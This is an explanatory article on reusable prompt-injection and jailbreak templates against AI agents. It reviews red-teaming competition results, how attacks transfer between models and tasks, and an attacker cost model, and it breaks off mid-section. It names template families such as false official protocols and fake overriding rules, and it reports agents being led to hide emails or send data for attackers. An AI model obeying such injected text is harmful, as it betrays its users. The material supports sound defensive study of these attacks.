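# Reusable attack templates against AI agents and the economics of sharing them

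## What a reusable attack on an AI agent is

A reusable attack on an AI agent is an attack that works again after the attacker changes one detail, such as the task, the victim or the underlying AI model. Once somebody has done the difficult work of finding it, anyone with a copy can change that detail and try it without knowing why it works. Computer security has had tools like this for decades. AI agents are different because they read ordinary language, and the attack may be just a few paragraphs of it.

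### Agents, jailbreaks and prompt injections

A language model by itself only produces text. An AI agent is a model that uses tools to do things such as read mail, browse the web or run code. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes this as a loop in which a program sends the model a prompt, reads the output, carries out any tool call in it (such as running a search or deleting a file) and puts the result into the next prompt. So anything the agent reads, including web pages and emails from strangers, enters the same stream of text as the user's instructions.

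Most of the trouble starts in that shared stream. NIST likens prompt injection to SQL injection, an old attack in which somebody types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 blog post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C warns against relying on this comparison. Programmers can stop SQL injection by keeping commands and data separate, so that the database never treats a visitor's input as a command. A language model has no such separation. It predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. David C thinks prompt injection may therefore never be fully fixed, and advises designers to limit what a system can do if an attack succeeds.

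A jailbreak is a way for a user to prompt a model that gets past its safeguards. A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a model from giving harmful help or obeying an attacker, such as training the model to refuse, or a classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests or outputs and blocks those it classifies as harmful. The attacker in a jailbreak is the user, and the harm usually falls on someone outside the conversation, such as the target of whatever the user wanted help with.

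A prompt injection is a set of instructions hidden in material an agent reads, which make it act for an attacker against its user. David C gives the example of a recruiter who has a model score CVs. One candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it, which cheats the recruiter, who is the user, without the candidate ever touching the recruiter's system. In NIST's scheme, prompt injection differs from jailbreaking in the access it requires. A jailbreaker only needs to send the model queries, while an injector needs control of some document, page or message that the model will later read.

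People often confuse jailbreaks with prompt injections. The programmer Simon Willison complained about this in a blog post and insisted in its title that they are not the same thing (Willison, 2024). NIST classes some attacks by the user as "direct prompt injection" and calls attacks that use hidden material "indirect". The two can overlap, because an attacker can use jailbreak wording in an injection to override the developer's rules for the model. According to the security vendor Pillar Security, a jailbreak exploits the model's "conscience", while a prompt injection exploits the application's trust boundaries.

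### Vulnerability, exploit and patch

The rest of the vocabulary comes from ordinary software. A vulnerability, in one definition in NIST's glossary, is a weakness that someone can exploit or trigger to produce an adverse effect. Brooklyn College's *Information Security* defines an exploit as a tool that misuses a vulnerability to attack a system. According to the software company Red Hat, someone usually has to find a vulnerability before anyone can build an exploit for it. A patch is a change to the installed software that removes the flaw, although NIST's *patching* entry also covers changes that only add features.

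With AI models, someone often stumbles on a text that works before anyone understands why. Nobody can point to the flaw because it lies somewhere in the billions of values that training produced. Developers usually respond with further training or a new classifier, neither of which removes the defect as correcting a line of code would. The crudest response is to block the known wording, but David C tells developers to be wary of this because an attacker has endless ways to rephrase.

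### The template and its neighbours

An attack template has a fixed part that the attacker reuses and one or more slots whose contents change with each use. A slot might hold a harmful question, a file name or the address of an account. The payload, which is what the attacker wants done, normally goes into a slot. The fixed part is meant to make the model treat the payload as something it should carry out. A forger can use a fake order form in the same way, reusing the letterhead and stamp and writing in new goods each time.

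*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition that produced the clearest published examples of reusable attacks. In it, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Each of the 41 scenarios specified a harmless user task, a place where the attacker could write, and a harmful action for the agent to take. In one, the attacker had to get an agent sorting mail to mark a message about an important contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

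The organisers then looked for attacks that had worked in several scenarios with only a sentence or a few words changed. They converted each successful text into a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning, then linked every pair of texts whose lists had a cosine similarity above 0.8, where 1 means the lists point in the same direction. Five groups of linked texts spanned at least three scenarios. The largest contained 63 texts, all by one participant, that present the conversation as a simulation with its own controls. Together, these texts succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios.

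That is a workable test for a template, with some gaps. It compares whole texts, so it could miss a template with a short fixed part wrapped around a long payload. It also starts from successful attacks, so it doesn't show how often the same template failed. Linking can put two rather different texts in one group if a third resembles both. The fifth group, 19 texts from nine participants, may reflect a shared habit more than a single template. Dziemian and colleagues caution that people could have converged on techniques they already knew.

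(Their paper uses "payload" for the entire text that the attacker plants. That is common in security writing, but it leaves no word for the part that says what the attacker is after.)

A general strategy is an idea that an attacker must write out afresh each time. Dziemian and colleagues identified 27 strategies in the competition's attacks, such as promising rewards and threatening punishment, or planting false reasoning for the model to continue. The average attempt combined about four. Two attacks that follow the same strategy can look completely different, so the researchers searched for templates separately. An attacker can share a template by copying and pasting it, but has to explain a strategy to someone with some talent for using it.

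A one-off attack has no blank that an attacker could usefully fill in differently, because it works only with the details of one case. For example, the message might refer to a real invoice that a particular employee is expecting that week.

Automated attack tools can produce either templates or one-off attacks. They are easy to confuse with templates because both let an unskilled person attack many times. NIST describes a common design in which one model writes candidate jailbreaks, the target answers them, and a third model judges the answers, with no human needed to improve the next candidate. Some searches produce a text that works for a single request. Others look for a string that makes the target comply with whatever request accompanies it, and that string becomes the fixed part of a template. A tool must run again and query the target repeatedly for every new one-off attack, while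 a template only needs its slot filled.

Researchers also have a reason to test agents with templates, even where tailored attacks might work better. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Plant, Persist, Trigger* that a reusable template represents an attacker who can spread one instruction across many tool results with little effort on each, so the threat is easy to repeat across tasks. They add that searching for more templates could give different results. A success rate from such a test therefore applies to the templates tested, and a determined attacker who adapts may do better.

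The nearest precedent is the exploit framework, a program that stores exploits in a standard form. The best known is Metasploit, which the security researcher H. D. Moore released in 2003. Its user picks an exploit for a known flaw, enters options such as the address of the target machine, and separately picks a payload, such as one that opens a remote command line. The options work like the slots in a template, and because the exploit and the payload are separate modules, different people can write them independently. Defenders use the same program to test their own networks. The comparison is weaker when it comes to identifying vulnerable targets. A Metasploit module attacks particular versions of a particular program, and an administrator can look up whether a machine runs one of them. A template for attacking a model consists of language and has no list of affected versions, so the only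 way to learn whether it currently works on a given model is to try it.

### What changes between one use and the next

"Reusable" can mean at least three different things, and a template may be good for one of them and useless for the others.

An attacker can, first, stay with one model and change the task. The template's slot holds the question in a jailbreak and the action in a prompt injection. This works when the weakness lies in how a request is made, so that what is being requested hardly matters. NIST relays two explanations of how such weaknesses arise. In the first, safety training didn't cover some style of input that the model can still understand, so many requests in that style get through. In the second, the attacker creates a conflict between the model's training to follow instructions and its training to refuse. Neither explanation depends on the topic of the request, as one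 would expect if the same attack works across topics.

If a company sells one email assistant to a million customers, they all get the same model, developer instructions, tools and safeguards, so an injection that works on one victim has a fair chance of working on the next. But victims' situations vary, which can make the template's slots hard to fill. In the competition, participants saw the whole preceding conversation and knew the exact tool call they had to provoke. Dziemian and colleagues point out that real attackers would first need reconnaissance to learn details such as message identifiers and tool names. A template that depends on facts only an insider has is hard to reuse in practice. Templates that need no facts about the victim are more worrying, because an attacker could leave one on a public page and wait for agents to visit.

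Jailbreaks have no real counterpart to this. Anyone else who uses a jailbreak on the same product is another attacker, so sharing a jailbreak adds only attackers, while sharing an injection also adds victims.

Reuse across models from different developers is the most surprising kind, because the companies train their models separately. NIST observes that techniques for getting around safeguards often work on different kinds of models, and that strings found on an open-weight model (one whose internal values anyone can download) have also worked on closed models, which outsiders can only query. Dziemian and colleagues suspect that models share weaknesses because developers train them to follow instructions in similar ways, but they infer this from the pattern of successful attacks and did not test the training itself. How well attacks carry over varies greatly depending on the model they were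 developed on and the model they are used against.

Reuse across different developers' models is easy to overcount, because separate products may run on the same model. Many firms build products on a model they license from another company, and NIST notes that a weakness in such a model can reach a wide range of applications. If two rival shopping assistants use the same model, an attack that works on both has transferred between products with different tools and developer instructions, but this is not evidence that it works on other developers' models.

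Published terms do not keep these distinctions clear. An attack transfers when it succeeds on a model or task other than the one it was made for, and it is universal when it works across many tasks or many models with little or no change. NIST uses "universal" only for attacks that work on a range of separate requests, and "transferable" only for those that work on models other than the one they were found on. Dziemian and colleagues call an attack universal when it does both. A news report of a "universal jailbreak" may therefore mean only that one text gets one model to answer many questions it would otherwise refuse.

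All of this also assumes that a successful attack will work again under identical conditions, but it may not, because models answer with some randomness. When the competition's organisers reran winning attacks against the same models, some failed.

### Hard cases

An attack that needs heavy rewriting for each new task is a strategy under the definition, because too little of the text stays fixed. The boundary is a matter of degree, and a better test than counting changed words is whether someone who does not understand the attack could adapt it from a one-line description of what goes in the slot. An attack that only works when adapted by someone with a feel for how the model reacts is not a template, because its text does not capture the skill needed to reuse it.

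Attacks that unfold over a conversation are hard to place on this line. NIST describes one that begins with innocent-looking messages and moves step by step towards the forbidden answer. Each message depends on the last reply, so there is hardly any fixed text to copy. Its inventors first carried it out by hand, then turned the strategy into a tool by having a second model write the messages. When a model can do the rewriting for very little money, repeating a strategy with a tool can cost about as little as reusing a template, so the distinction matters less to the attacker's budget than to the defender. A filter may stop every copy of a template by recognising its fixed part, but it has no fixed part to recognise when a tool writes new text each time.

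Rewording a refused request until the model answers is not always a jailbreak, which NIST defines by its aim of circumventing the restrictions on a model's output. For example, a programmer might ask a model to fix a security hole in a program, get a refusal, and then get the answer after explaining the purpose more clearly. If the model's developer was always willing to give that help, the programmer has only corrected a mistaken refusal, and no safeguard has failed.

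Intention alone is a weak test, because an honest request and a dishonest one can be identical. It helps to ask whether the developer meant to withhold the output, but this can be unclear in security work, where the same description of a flaw is useful both to the person repairing it and to the person breaking in. It also helps to check whether the slot works for other requests. A new phrasing that only gets an answer about this program is a clarification, but if strangers can put plainly harmful requests in the same slot and get those answered too, it is a template, even if its first user was innocent.

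The last case is a flaw in one product's code that happens to involve AI. For example, an assistant's web page might show one customer's saved conversations to another because a programmer forgot a permission check. This is an ordinary vulnerability that an ordinary patch will fix. NIST acknowledges that AI systems inherit the usual weaknesses of software, and reserves its separate category for attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of the models. An attack is of this ordinary kind if it would still have worked had the model behaved perfectly, because the fault is then in the code around the model.

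Many real attacks exploit both the model and the product around it. An injection may get the model to reveal private data, then rely on a product feature, such as the automatic display of images from outside addresses, to send that data to the attacker. If the company patches the image display, that particular theft stops. But the injected text still works on the model as well as it did before, and an attacker can reuse it against another product that has its own way of sending data out.

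## How well one attack carries over to other models and tasks

Nobody can tell from reading a template which models it will work on, so researchers collect attacks that succeeded on one model or task and try them on others. The largest collections come from public contests with prize money. The security company Gray Swan ran two of these, and a group led by Microsoft researchers ran a third. Each contest counted success differently, so the same 5% success rate in two contests may describe very different models.

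### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

The five groups of near-identical attacks came from Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a three-week competition with $40,000 in prizes. Dziemian and colleagues published the results in March 2026. Of the competition's 41 scenarios, 18 gave the agent tools for jobs such as shopping or handling appointments, 15 set it to work on a software project, and 8 had it operate a screen with mouse and keyboard. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no hint of it. A program checked the action, and a language model graded the reply.

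The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts, counting each distinct text once per model and scenario. Of these, 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Attacks succeeded most often against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%) and least often against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%). Excluding four pilot scenarios, participants found at least one working attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 remaining scenarios and on Opus 4.5 in 13.

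The contest's ranking probably reflects how well the models resist attack rather than where participants spent their time. The organisers hid the models' names and shuffled their order for each participant, and they found no clear relation between a model's attack success rate and the number of people who attacked it. General ability did not explain the ranking well. The correlation between a model's score on a hard science test and its attack success rate was −0.31, which is not statistically significant with so few models. Participants also kept succeeding at a fairly steady rate against every model, so they had not run out of ideas when the contest closed.

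The organisers asked vendors to switch off the separate classifiers that some of them run by default, and participants knew more about their targets than most real attackers would. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single message. That seems too strong, because a skilled attacker could do much better than the average attempt, even with less information. The rates count every failed attempt, including those by beginners, and the 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity.

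### Attacks on robust models work on weak ones

To measure transfer, the organisers took up to nine successful attacks for each pairing of model and scenario, 2,679 in all, and ran them on all 13 models, plus two that had not been in the contest. Each attempt in this rerun was one run of a text that had already worked at least once, so the success rates are much higher than in the contest. Of the attacks, 53% worked on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL, 51% on Amazon's Nova 1 Premier and 2.5% on Opus 4.5.

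Even the 2.5% figure overstates transfer to Opus 4.5. It amounts to about 67 successes, but the attacks tested included the 44 that had originally succeeded against Opus 4.5. At least half of those worked again, so at least a third of the 67 successes were not transfers.

The results depend heavily on which model an attack had originally beaten:

| Model the attacks first beat | Attacks in the set | Success when rerun on other models |
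|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | 44% to 81% on every other model |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | 12% to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 454 | 1% to 5% on Opus 4.5, over 10% on every other model |
| Qwen3 VL | 276 | 0% on Opus 4.5, 1% on Sonnet 4.5, 25% to 64% on more vulnerable models |

An attack that beats a robust model will usually beat a weak one too, but success against a weak model is little evidence that an attack will work on a robust one. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, describes the same pattern in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. CAISI staff contributed to the analysis, so this is not independent confirmation.

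The asymmetry would be expected if every attack had a strength, every model had a resistance, and an attack worked whenever its strength was greater. An attack that beat the most resistant model would then beat all the others, while one that only just beat the weakest would beat nothing else. The Arena results look like a noisy version of this. But a single scale of strength only makes sense if the models have something in common. If their weaknesses were unrelated, the 44 attacks that broke Opus 4.5 would have done about as well on other models as an average attempt in the contest, which worked at most 8.5% of the time. They worked at least 44% of the time, so the models do have something in common, although we can't tell from the asymmetry what it is.

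Much of the noise comes from the models' own randomness, which made many attacks fail even on the models where they had first succeeded. Attacks on Claude and GPT models worked again at rates of 50% or more. An attack that fails on a second model may have failed by chance, and one run per model is too few to tell. The headline figure is also based on only 44 texts. Chance alone gives each of those rates a margin of error of roughly plus or minus 12 to 15 percentage points, and the margin is wider if several of the texts are variations on one idea.

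### One text, many tasks

The rerun changed the model but kept each attack in its original scenario. The five groups of near-identical attacks are better evidence of whether attacks carry over to other tasks, because each group includes successful attacks from at least three scenarios.

| General type | Texts | Scenarios | Models | Contributors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated setting | 63 | 21 | 9 | 1 |
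| False official protocol | 11 | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| False list of overriding rules | 18 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Invented behaviour modes | 6 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Harmless opening, then instructions | 19 | 3 | 9 | 9 |

Each of the top four groups came from a single person, which suggests that finding a template that works this widely is rare, or at least that few of the 464 participants exploited one. Successes against two of the models, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1, rose sharply at about the time participants discovered such templates.

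The template in the top row worked against nine models and in 21 scenarios, but its 63 successful texts can account for at most 63 of the 189 possible pairings of model and scenario. Nobody outside the contest knows whether the author tried the other pairings and failed or never tried them. The table therefore shows how widely the template worked but not its success rate, which would require data on failures as well.

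An attack can also work on many models but in few tasks. The bottom group worked on nine models, as many as the top group, but in only three scenarios. Its texts hide an instruction behind ordinary material such as a job application, which may suit only certain tasks.

The kind of agent matters too. When Dziemian and colleagues ranked strategies by success rate within tool use, coding and computer use, the top three were almost entirely different in each. The only strategy that appeared in more than one list was hiding a harmful command among harmless ones. An attacker with a good template for a shopping assistant should not expect much from it against a coding agent. (The rankings are probably fragile, though. The best strategy overall succeeded in 4.3% of attempts, against 3.2% for all attempts together, and some participants used one strategy over and over.)

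Overall, attacks succeeded less often against coding agents, in 2.5% of attempts compared with 4.8% for tool use. The organisers built the coding scenarios from real transcripts and suspect that these scenarios more closely resembled the models' safety training. If they are right, results from artificial scenarios may overstate how widely templates work in real products.

### The 2025 agent competition

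Gray Swan had run a larger contest a year earlier, in March and April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (July 2025) reports that nearly 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 scenarios, and that more than 62,000 of those attempts succeeded. In some scenarios, the participant was the user and tried to talk the agent into breaking its operator's rules, which is closer to jailbreaking. In others, the participant hid instructions in material that the agent read.

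Overall, attacks in the paper succeeded in 12.7% of user sessions, and one session can contain several attempts. The success rate would be about 3.4% if counted per attempt, as in the Arena. Hidden instructions succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct requests in 5.7%.

The organisers built another test set, of 4,700 attacks, and ran it on 19 models. A single attack per scenario made models break their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios. With ten attacks per scenario, most models broke their rules in close to 100% of them. The attacks also worked on two models that had not been in the contest, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini, even though no participant had tuned an attack to them.

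Attacks that had beaten more robust models again worked more widely. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk about Gray Swan's contests, Andy Zou said that 15% to 50% of attacks carry over between models. Zou also co-wrote the Arena paper, and the same company ran both contests on the same platform. The pattern held for newer models and new scenarios, but a different research group using different methods might find it weaker.

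*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* also reports a success rate for one template across many tasks, which the Arena paper does not. The template was a text with a slot for the harmful request. It worked in 58%, 50% and 45% of the tested scenarios on three Google models from the Gemini 1.5 and 2.0 generations, and in 33% on both Cohere's Command-R and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. These were among the easier models to attack, and the same paper describes most attacks in the contest as closely tailored to one pairing of model and task. Still, an attacker could have broken about a third or more of the scenarios on each of these five models just by filling in the slot.

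### From an email assistant to a coding agent

In the Arena, the agent was certain to read what participants wrote. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which each participant sent an email to a simulated assistant. At the harder levels, the assistant read the email only if it picked it out of a mailbox when its user asked a question. The email then had to get past any detectors and make the assistant send a message with the right recipient and contents. Participants could not see the assistant's output and did not know the exact name of the tool they had to trigger, but they knew which defences they faced and learned how far each submission had got.

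Between December 2024 and April 2025, 839 participants made 461,640 submissions, of which 208,095 were distinct. In the main phase, fewer than 1% of submissions passed every step. Real attackers probably face conditions closer to these than to the Arena's, and the extra steps evidently stop many attacks that would otherwise have worked. Emails that detectors caught were more likely to have triggered the tool than emails they missed, which suggests a trade-off between being persuasive and avoiding detection.

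The contest used two fairly small models, Microsoft's Phi-3-medium and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. The organisers later replayed its attacks on four other models. They counted an attack as successful if the model made the unauthorised tool call, which is a looser test than the contest's. The success rate was 58% on GPT-4o, 47% on GPT-5 mini, 32% on Meta SecAlign (which Meta trained to resist prompt injection) and 22.8% on GPT-5 at a high reasoning setting.

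The results for SecAlign and GPT-5 are striking because both had looked almost immune on older benchmarks. Fewer than 5% of attacks had worked against SecAlign, and at most 0.2% had worked against GPT-5 on the benchmarks that tested agents. These older benchmarks mostly repeat a few well-known templates. A model can learn to ignore those templates and still follow instructions in an email that reads like a hurried note from a colleague, which is how many of the winning entries were written.

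Abdelnabi and colleagues also tested the attacks on other tasks, always with GPT-4o as the target. For a coding agent, they kept the attack texts unchanged but gave the agent new instructions and the job of analysing a data file, with the emails as entries in that file. The unadapted attacks succeeded 37% of the time, a substantial drop from 58% with the email assistant. The harmful action stayed the same, though. The coding agent also had a tool for sending email, and the attacks were still meant to make it send one. The experiment shows that an attack can still work when the agent's instructions and task change. It does not show whether the same attack template would work with a different payload.

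Two further experiments did change the payload. A language model rewrote successful attacks to make the agent upload a file, which worked 28% of the time, or delete a calendar entry, which worked 45% of the time. This is a borderline case of a template, because the model paraphrased the whole text instead of just filling in a blank.

In a last experiment, GPT-5.4 read batches of successful attacks, sorted their techniques into 12 families, and used these to write 500 new attacks. Without any trial and error, 90 of them worked on GPT-5.4-mini and 10 on GPT-5.2. Here the strategies carried over rather than the original texts, and GPT-5.4 supplied the skill that a person would otherwise need.

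### Why attacks carry over

There are at least three explanations for transfer, and each makes different predictions.

If shared training methods are responsible, attacks should carry over best between models that one developer trained in much the same way. This fits the results of the 2025 competition, where Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet had similar weaknesses, as did GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. It also fits the Arena results, where the only attacks from another model that worked on Opus 4.5 more than 10% of the time came from Sonnet 4.5, also a Claude model.

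*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) tested transfer more directly by comparing 20 open-weight models from three families, in all 380 ordered pairs. The study measured how similar the models' internal representations (the numbers a model computes as it reads) were on 10,000 ordinary prompts, and how strongly a fixed set of jailbreaks transferred between the two models in each pair. Pairs with very similar representations never showed weak transfer, but some pairs with dissimilar representations also showed strong transfer, so similarity looks sufficient but not necessary. This supports the idea that models which process text alike are vulnerable to the same attacks, though similar representations could have causes other than similar safety training.

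Dziemian and colleagues lean towards explaining transfer by a weakness in instruction following that most current models share, and CAISI mentions this as a possibility. If they are right, the kind of attack should matter more than the model's developer. Text that falsely presents itself as authoritative should work on models from many companies and with almost any payload. The largest group in the Arena fits that description fairly well. However, Opus 4.5 is also trained to follow instructions, and it resisted 97.5% of the rerun attacks, so one developer has evidently found a way to remove much of the shared weakness, whatever it is.

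These two accounts overlap, since the weakness presumably comes from training. An experiment could separate them by giving copies of one base model different kinds of instruction training and running the same attacks on each copy. If the attacks worked equally well on all the copies, the details of training would matter less than the first account requires.

The third explanation is that people adapt successful attacks from one model to another. Arena participants could do this because they saw which attacks worked, and Dziemian and colleagues warn that it may inflate their transfer results. LLMail-Inject teams also often worked on one level for a long time before trying a successful approach on others. This could help explain the asymmetry in particular. If most participants developed their attacks on an easy model and only then turned to Opus 4.5, many of the 44 attacks that broke it would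 already have beaten weaker models, so they would work on those models again in the rerun. The order in which each participant attacked the models would show how often this happened.

Copying can't fully explain why attacks carry over, because they also work on models that no participant could have practised on. OpenAI released GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini after LLMail-Inject had ended, and the contest's attacks worked on them 22.8% and 47% of the time, respectively. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) describes an early program that searched automatically for jailbreak strings on two open-weight models, Vicuna and Guanaco, without anyone adapting them by hand. The strings it found worked more than 45% of the time on the closed models Claude 1 and GPT-4, and more than 85% of the time on GPT-3.5. Copying may well exaggerate the asymmetry in the Arena, but models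 must also share some weaknesses.

### Old attacks on newer models

Developers have since replaced most of the models in these contests, and the old attacks often do worse on the replacements. In the Arena rerun, the same set of attacks worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro.

The decline varies widely between developers. Reflection, which releases open-weight models, tested one fixed template on eleven such models for its *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026). The template came from AgentDojo, a set of agent tests published in 2024. Reflection ran 949 episodes per model and changed only the attacker's goal. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash never carried out that goal. GLM-5.3 did so in 0.1% of episodes, Reflection's own Beam in 3.1%, GPT-OSS-120B in 32.5% and Inkling 1T in 43.4%.

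A single model update can be enough to make a template stop working. The template worked in 17.9% of episodes on DeepSeek V4 Flash, the version before V4.1. Changing the product but not the model can have nearly as large an effect. When Reflection added a short set of instructions telling the agent to treat whatever its tools returned as data, the attack's success rate on Inkling 1T fell from 43.4% to 1.1%. The same attack could therefore succeed at very different rates against two companies' agents, even if both run on Inkling.

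A later test set contains 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios, drawn from Gray Swan's competition rounds in the first half of 2026. Gray Swan chose these attacks because they had transferred well between models. Anthropic reported results on the set in September 2026, in the system card (a developer's report on its tests of a new model) for Claude Fable 5.1. An attacker's probability of success against Fable 5.1 was 0.1% with one attempt and 1.0% within 15 attempts. For Claude Opus 5, the figures were 0.4% and 4.8%. Among other companies' models, Gemini 3.7 Flash did best, at 9.2% within 15 attempts, and most were between 24% and 53%.

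Anthropic left out models that contestants had attacked directly, because attacks tailored to a model make it look worse than models that were never in the contest. The figures are therefore a fairly clean measure of how old attacks carry over to models the attackers had never seen. The comparison between companies is not entirely fair, because the Claude models ran with Anthropic's standard blocking classifiers but without its protections against prompt injection, while the other companies' models ran as their public versions, with whatever safeguards those included.

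Anthropic warns that a low success rate for old attacks may reveal little about how a model will handle new ones. The same system card describes an automated attacker called Shade, which Gray Swan trains on earlier Claude models and then runs unchanged on later ones. Shade gets 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. Against Opus 5 with reasoning on and without the extra protections, 2.7% of its attempts succeeded. A stronger version, with longer training and more varied attacks, succeeded in 90.9% of attempts without the protections and 18.2% with them. By comparison, single attempts from a fixed collection of attacks succeeded against the same model 0.4% of the time. Anthropic considers the Shade test much easier for the attacker than real conditions, because Shade trains on the same scenarios it is later tested on.

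An older model's weaknesses can also remain a problem after a newer model replaces it. When Anthropic's classifiers flag a request to Fable 5.1 as a possible cybersecurity or biology risk, the product passes it to an older model. In a test of browser agents, Anthropic tried attacks that professional testers had written against Claude Opus 4.7 on its later models. Without the extra protections, 29 attempts (2.6%) succeeded against Fable 5.1. In 20 of those 29, Opus 4.8 had answered in Fable's place and followed the attacker's instructions.

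## What reuse does to the cost of an attack

An attack that succeeds once in 200 attempts can still be profitable if each attempt is cheap enough, especially if someone else paid to find the attack. Simple arithmetic shows when such an attack is profitable and what a developer can do about it.

### A simple cost model

Finding an attack template has a fixed cost, F, which covers the finder's time and the fees for querying models, including what was spent on ideas that failed. Each use of the template, which means filling it in and trying it once on one target, has a marginal cost, c. N is the number of uses, p is the share of uses that succeed, and V is the value of one success to the attacker.

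If an attack costs F to develop and c each time it is used, the average cost per use over N uses is F/N + c. A one-off attack therefore costs F + c. Reusing a template spreads F over more uses, so the average cost falls towards c.

A use brings in pV on average, so the expected profit from N uses is N(pV − c) − F. Setting this to zero gives the break-even number of uses:

N = F / (pV − c)

This only makes sense if pV is greater than c. Otherwise the attacker loses money on the average attempt, and more attempts add to the loss.

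Here is an example with invented figures. Someone spends $5,000 finding a template. Each attempt costs 10 cents, 0.5% of attempts succeed, a success is worth $50, and the attacker makes 1,000 attempts a day. The average attempt brings in 25 cents and leaves 15 cents after costs, so the finder earns $150 a day and needs about 33 days to recover the $5,000. If the developer fixes the weakness after ten days, the finder has lost $3,500, while someone who got the template free has made $1,500.

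Now suppose the developer lowers the template's success rate, but not to zero. The table shows both people's positions after ten days at different rates, if they keep going.

| Success rate per attempt | Average gain per attempt | Days for finder to break even | Finder after ten days | Copier after ten days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $0.15 | 33 | −$3,500 | +$1,500 |
| 0.3% | $0.05 | 100 | −$4,500 | +$500 |
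| 0.2% | $0.00 | never | −$5,000 | $0 |
| 0.1% | −$0.05 | never | −$5,500 | −$500 |

Fast fixes therefore deter finders more than copiers, while lower success rates deter both. A fix limits how many times an attack can be used, and the finder needs many uses to recover a fixed cost, whereas the copier profits from the first day. A lower success rate reduces everyone's profit per attempt, and below c/V (0.2% in this example) nobody makes a profit. For the finder, a drop from 0.5% to 0.3% triples the time needed to break even.

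A fast fix can still stop copiers indirectly by discouraging the finder from looking for an attack, which leaves nothing to copy. But this only works on finders who plan to earn their money back by using the attack. Someone who sells the template, or who searches for a prize or for fun, doesn't need the attack to keep working for 33 days.

### Attacks that scale and attacks that don't

Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research worked out much of this logic for ordinary cybercrime in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010). A scalable attack, such as spam, costs almost the same however many people it reaches. A targeted attack takes effort for each victim, so it reaches far fewer people, and the attacker must choose victims who are worth more than average. This works only if value is visible and concentrated in a few hands. Wealth is concentrated this way, and Herley puts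 the share of Americans with above-average wealth at under 2%. Targeting any of the others lowers the attacker's average return, which helps explain why so many people neglect security and come to no harm.

Herley and Dinei Florêncio took this further in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011). Knowing the name of somebody's dog may occasionally get an attacker into a bank account, and the attack looks easy if you consider only a victim it works on. But finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the attack would yield. Many technically possible attacks never happen for this reason.

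A template can fall on either side of Herley's line, depending on what goes in its slots. If the attacker can fill them automatically, the next victim costs almost nothing. If each victim requires ten minutes of research by someone earning $12 an hour, c rises to at least $2, while the average attempt in the invented example still brings in only 25 cents. It therefore matters a lot whether an injection needs facts about the victim, such as the message identifiers that participants in the Arena were given and did not have to find.

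Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, formally defines an attack as scalable if doubling the number of people attacked adds very little to the total cost. The template in the example meets this definition at first, since going from 10,000 to 20,000 uses raises the total cost only from $6,000 to $7,000, but going from one million to two million uses nearly doubles it, from $105,000 to $205,000. Any cost that recurs with each use will eventually have this effect, so Herley suggests that defenders impose small charges on attackers.

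Such charges would be easier to impose on jailbreaks than on prompt injections, because a jailbreaker usually pays for the queries or at least needs an account. With an injection, the victim's side pays to run the model, so an attacker who has put a malicious page on the web pays nothing more for each additional agent that reads it.

Herley also insists that gaining access to something doesn't guarantee money. Banks can reverse most transfers, so a thief with a stolen password needs a money mule, a recruit who accepts the transfer and sends the money on in a form the bank can't recall. A thief can use each mule for only one or two transfers. Thieves can't recruit enough mules to use the millions of passwords they can steal, so most stolen passwords are worth very little.

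Agent tests usually count a forbidden tool call as a success, whether or not an attacker could have profited from it. If an injection works on 5% of agents but the attacker can profit from only one in ten of those successes, p in the formula should be 0.5%.

Refunds may be an exception, because the agent hands over money directly. *Language Model Agents Under Attack* (Zhang, 2025) tested five models as customer-service agents, using 100 scripts in which a customer pushes for a concession that company policy forbids. Airline support was the easiest of the ten kinds of service to exploit. Other models scored only the agents' first replies, and the agents had no tools, so no refund was paid. A real refund normally requires a purchase and a named customer, which would limit how often one person could repeat the attack.

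Finding the right victims is a separate expense. Suppose one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and the attacker needs one attack in 20 to pay off. Herley calculates that the attacker would have to find a visible feature that is 500 times as common among worthwhile victims as among everyone else. Medical tests rarely come close to that ratio. Someone with a cheap template can attack everybody instead of selecting victims, but this is conspicuous and alerts both defenders and rival attackers.

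### Why attackers keep using old exploits

If a new attack is expensive to develop and an old one is almost free to use, a sensible attacker will stick with the old one until it is no longer profitable. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021) modeled this idea mathematically in *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model* and tested the model on attacks recorded by Symantec's security software.

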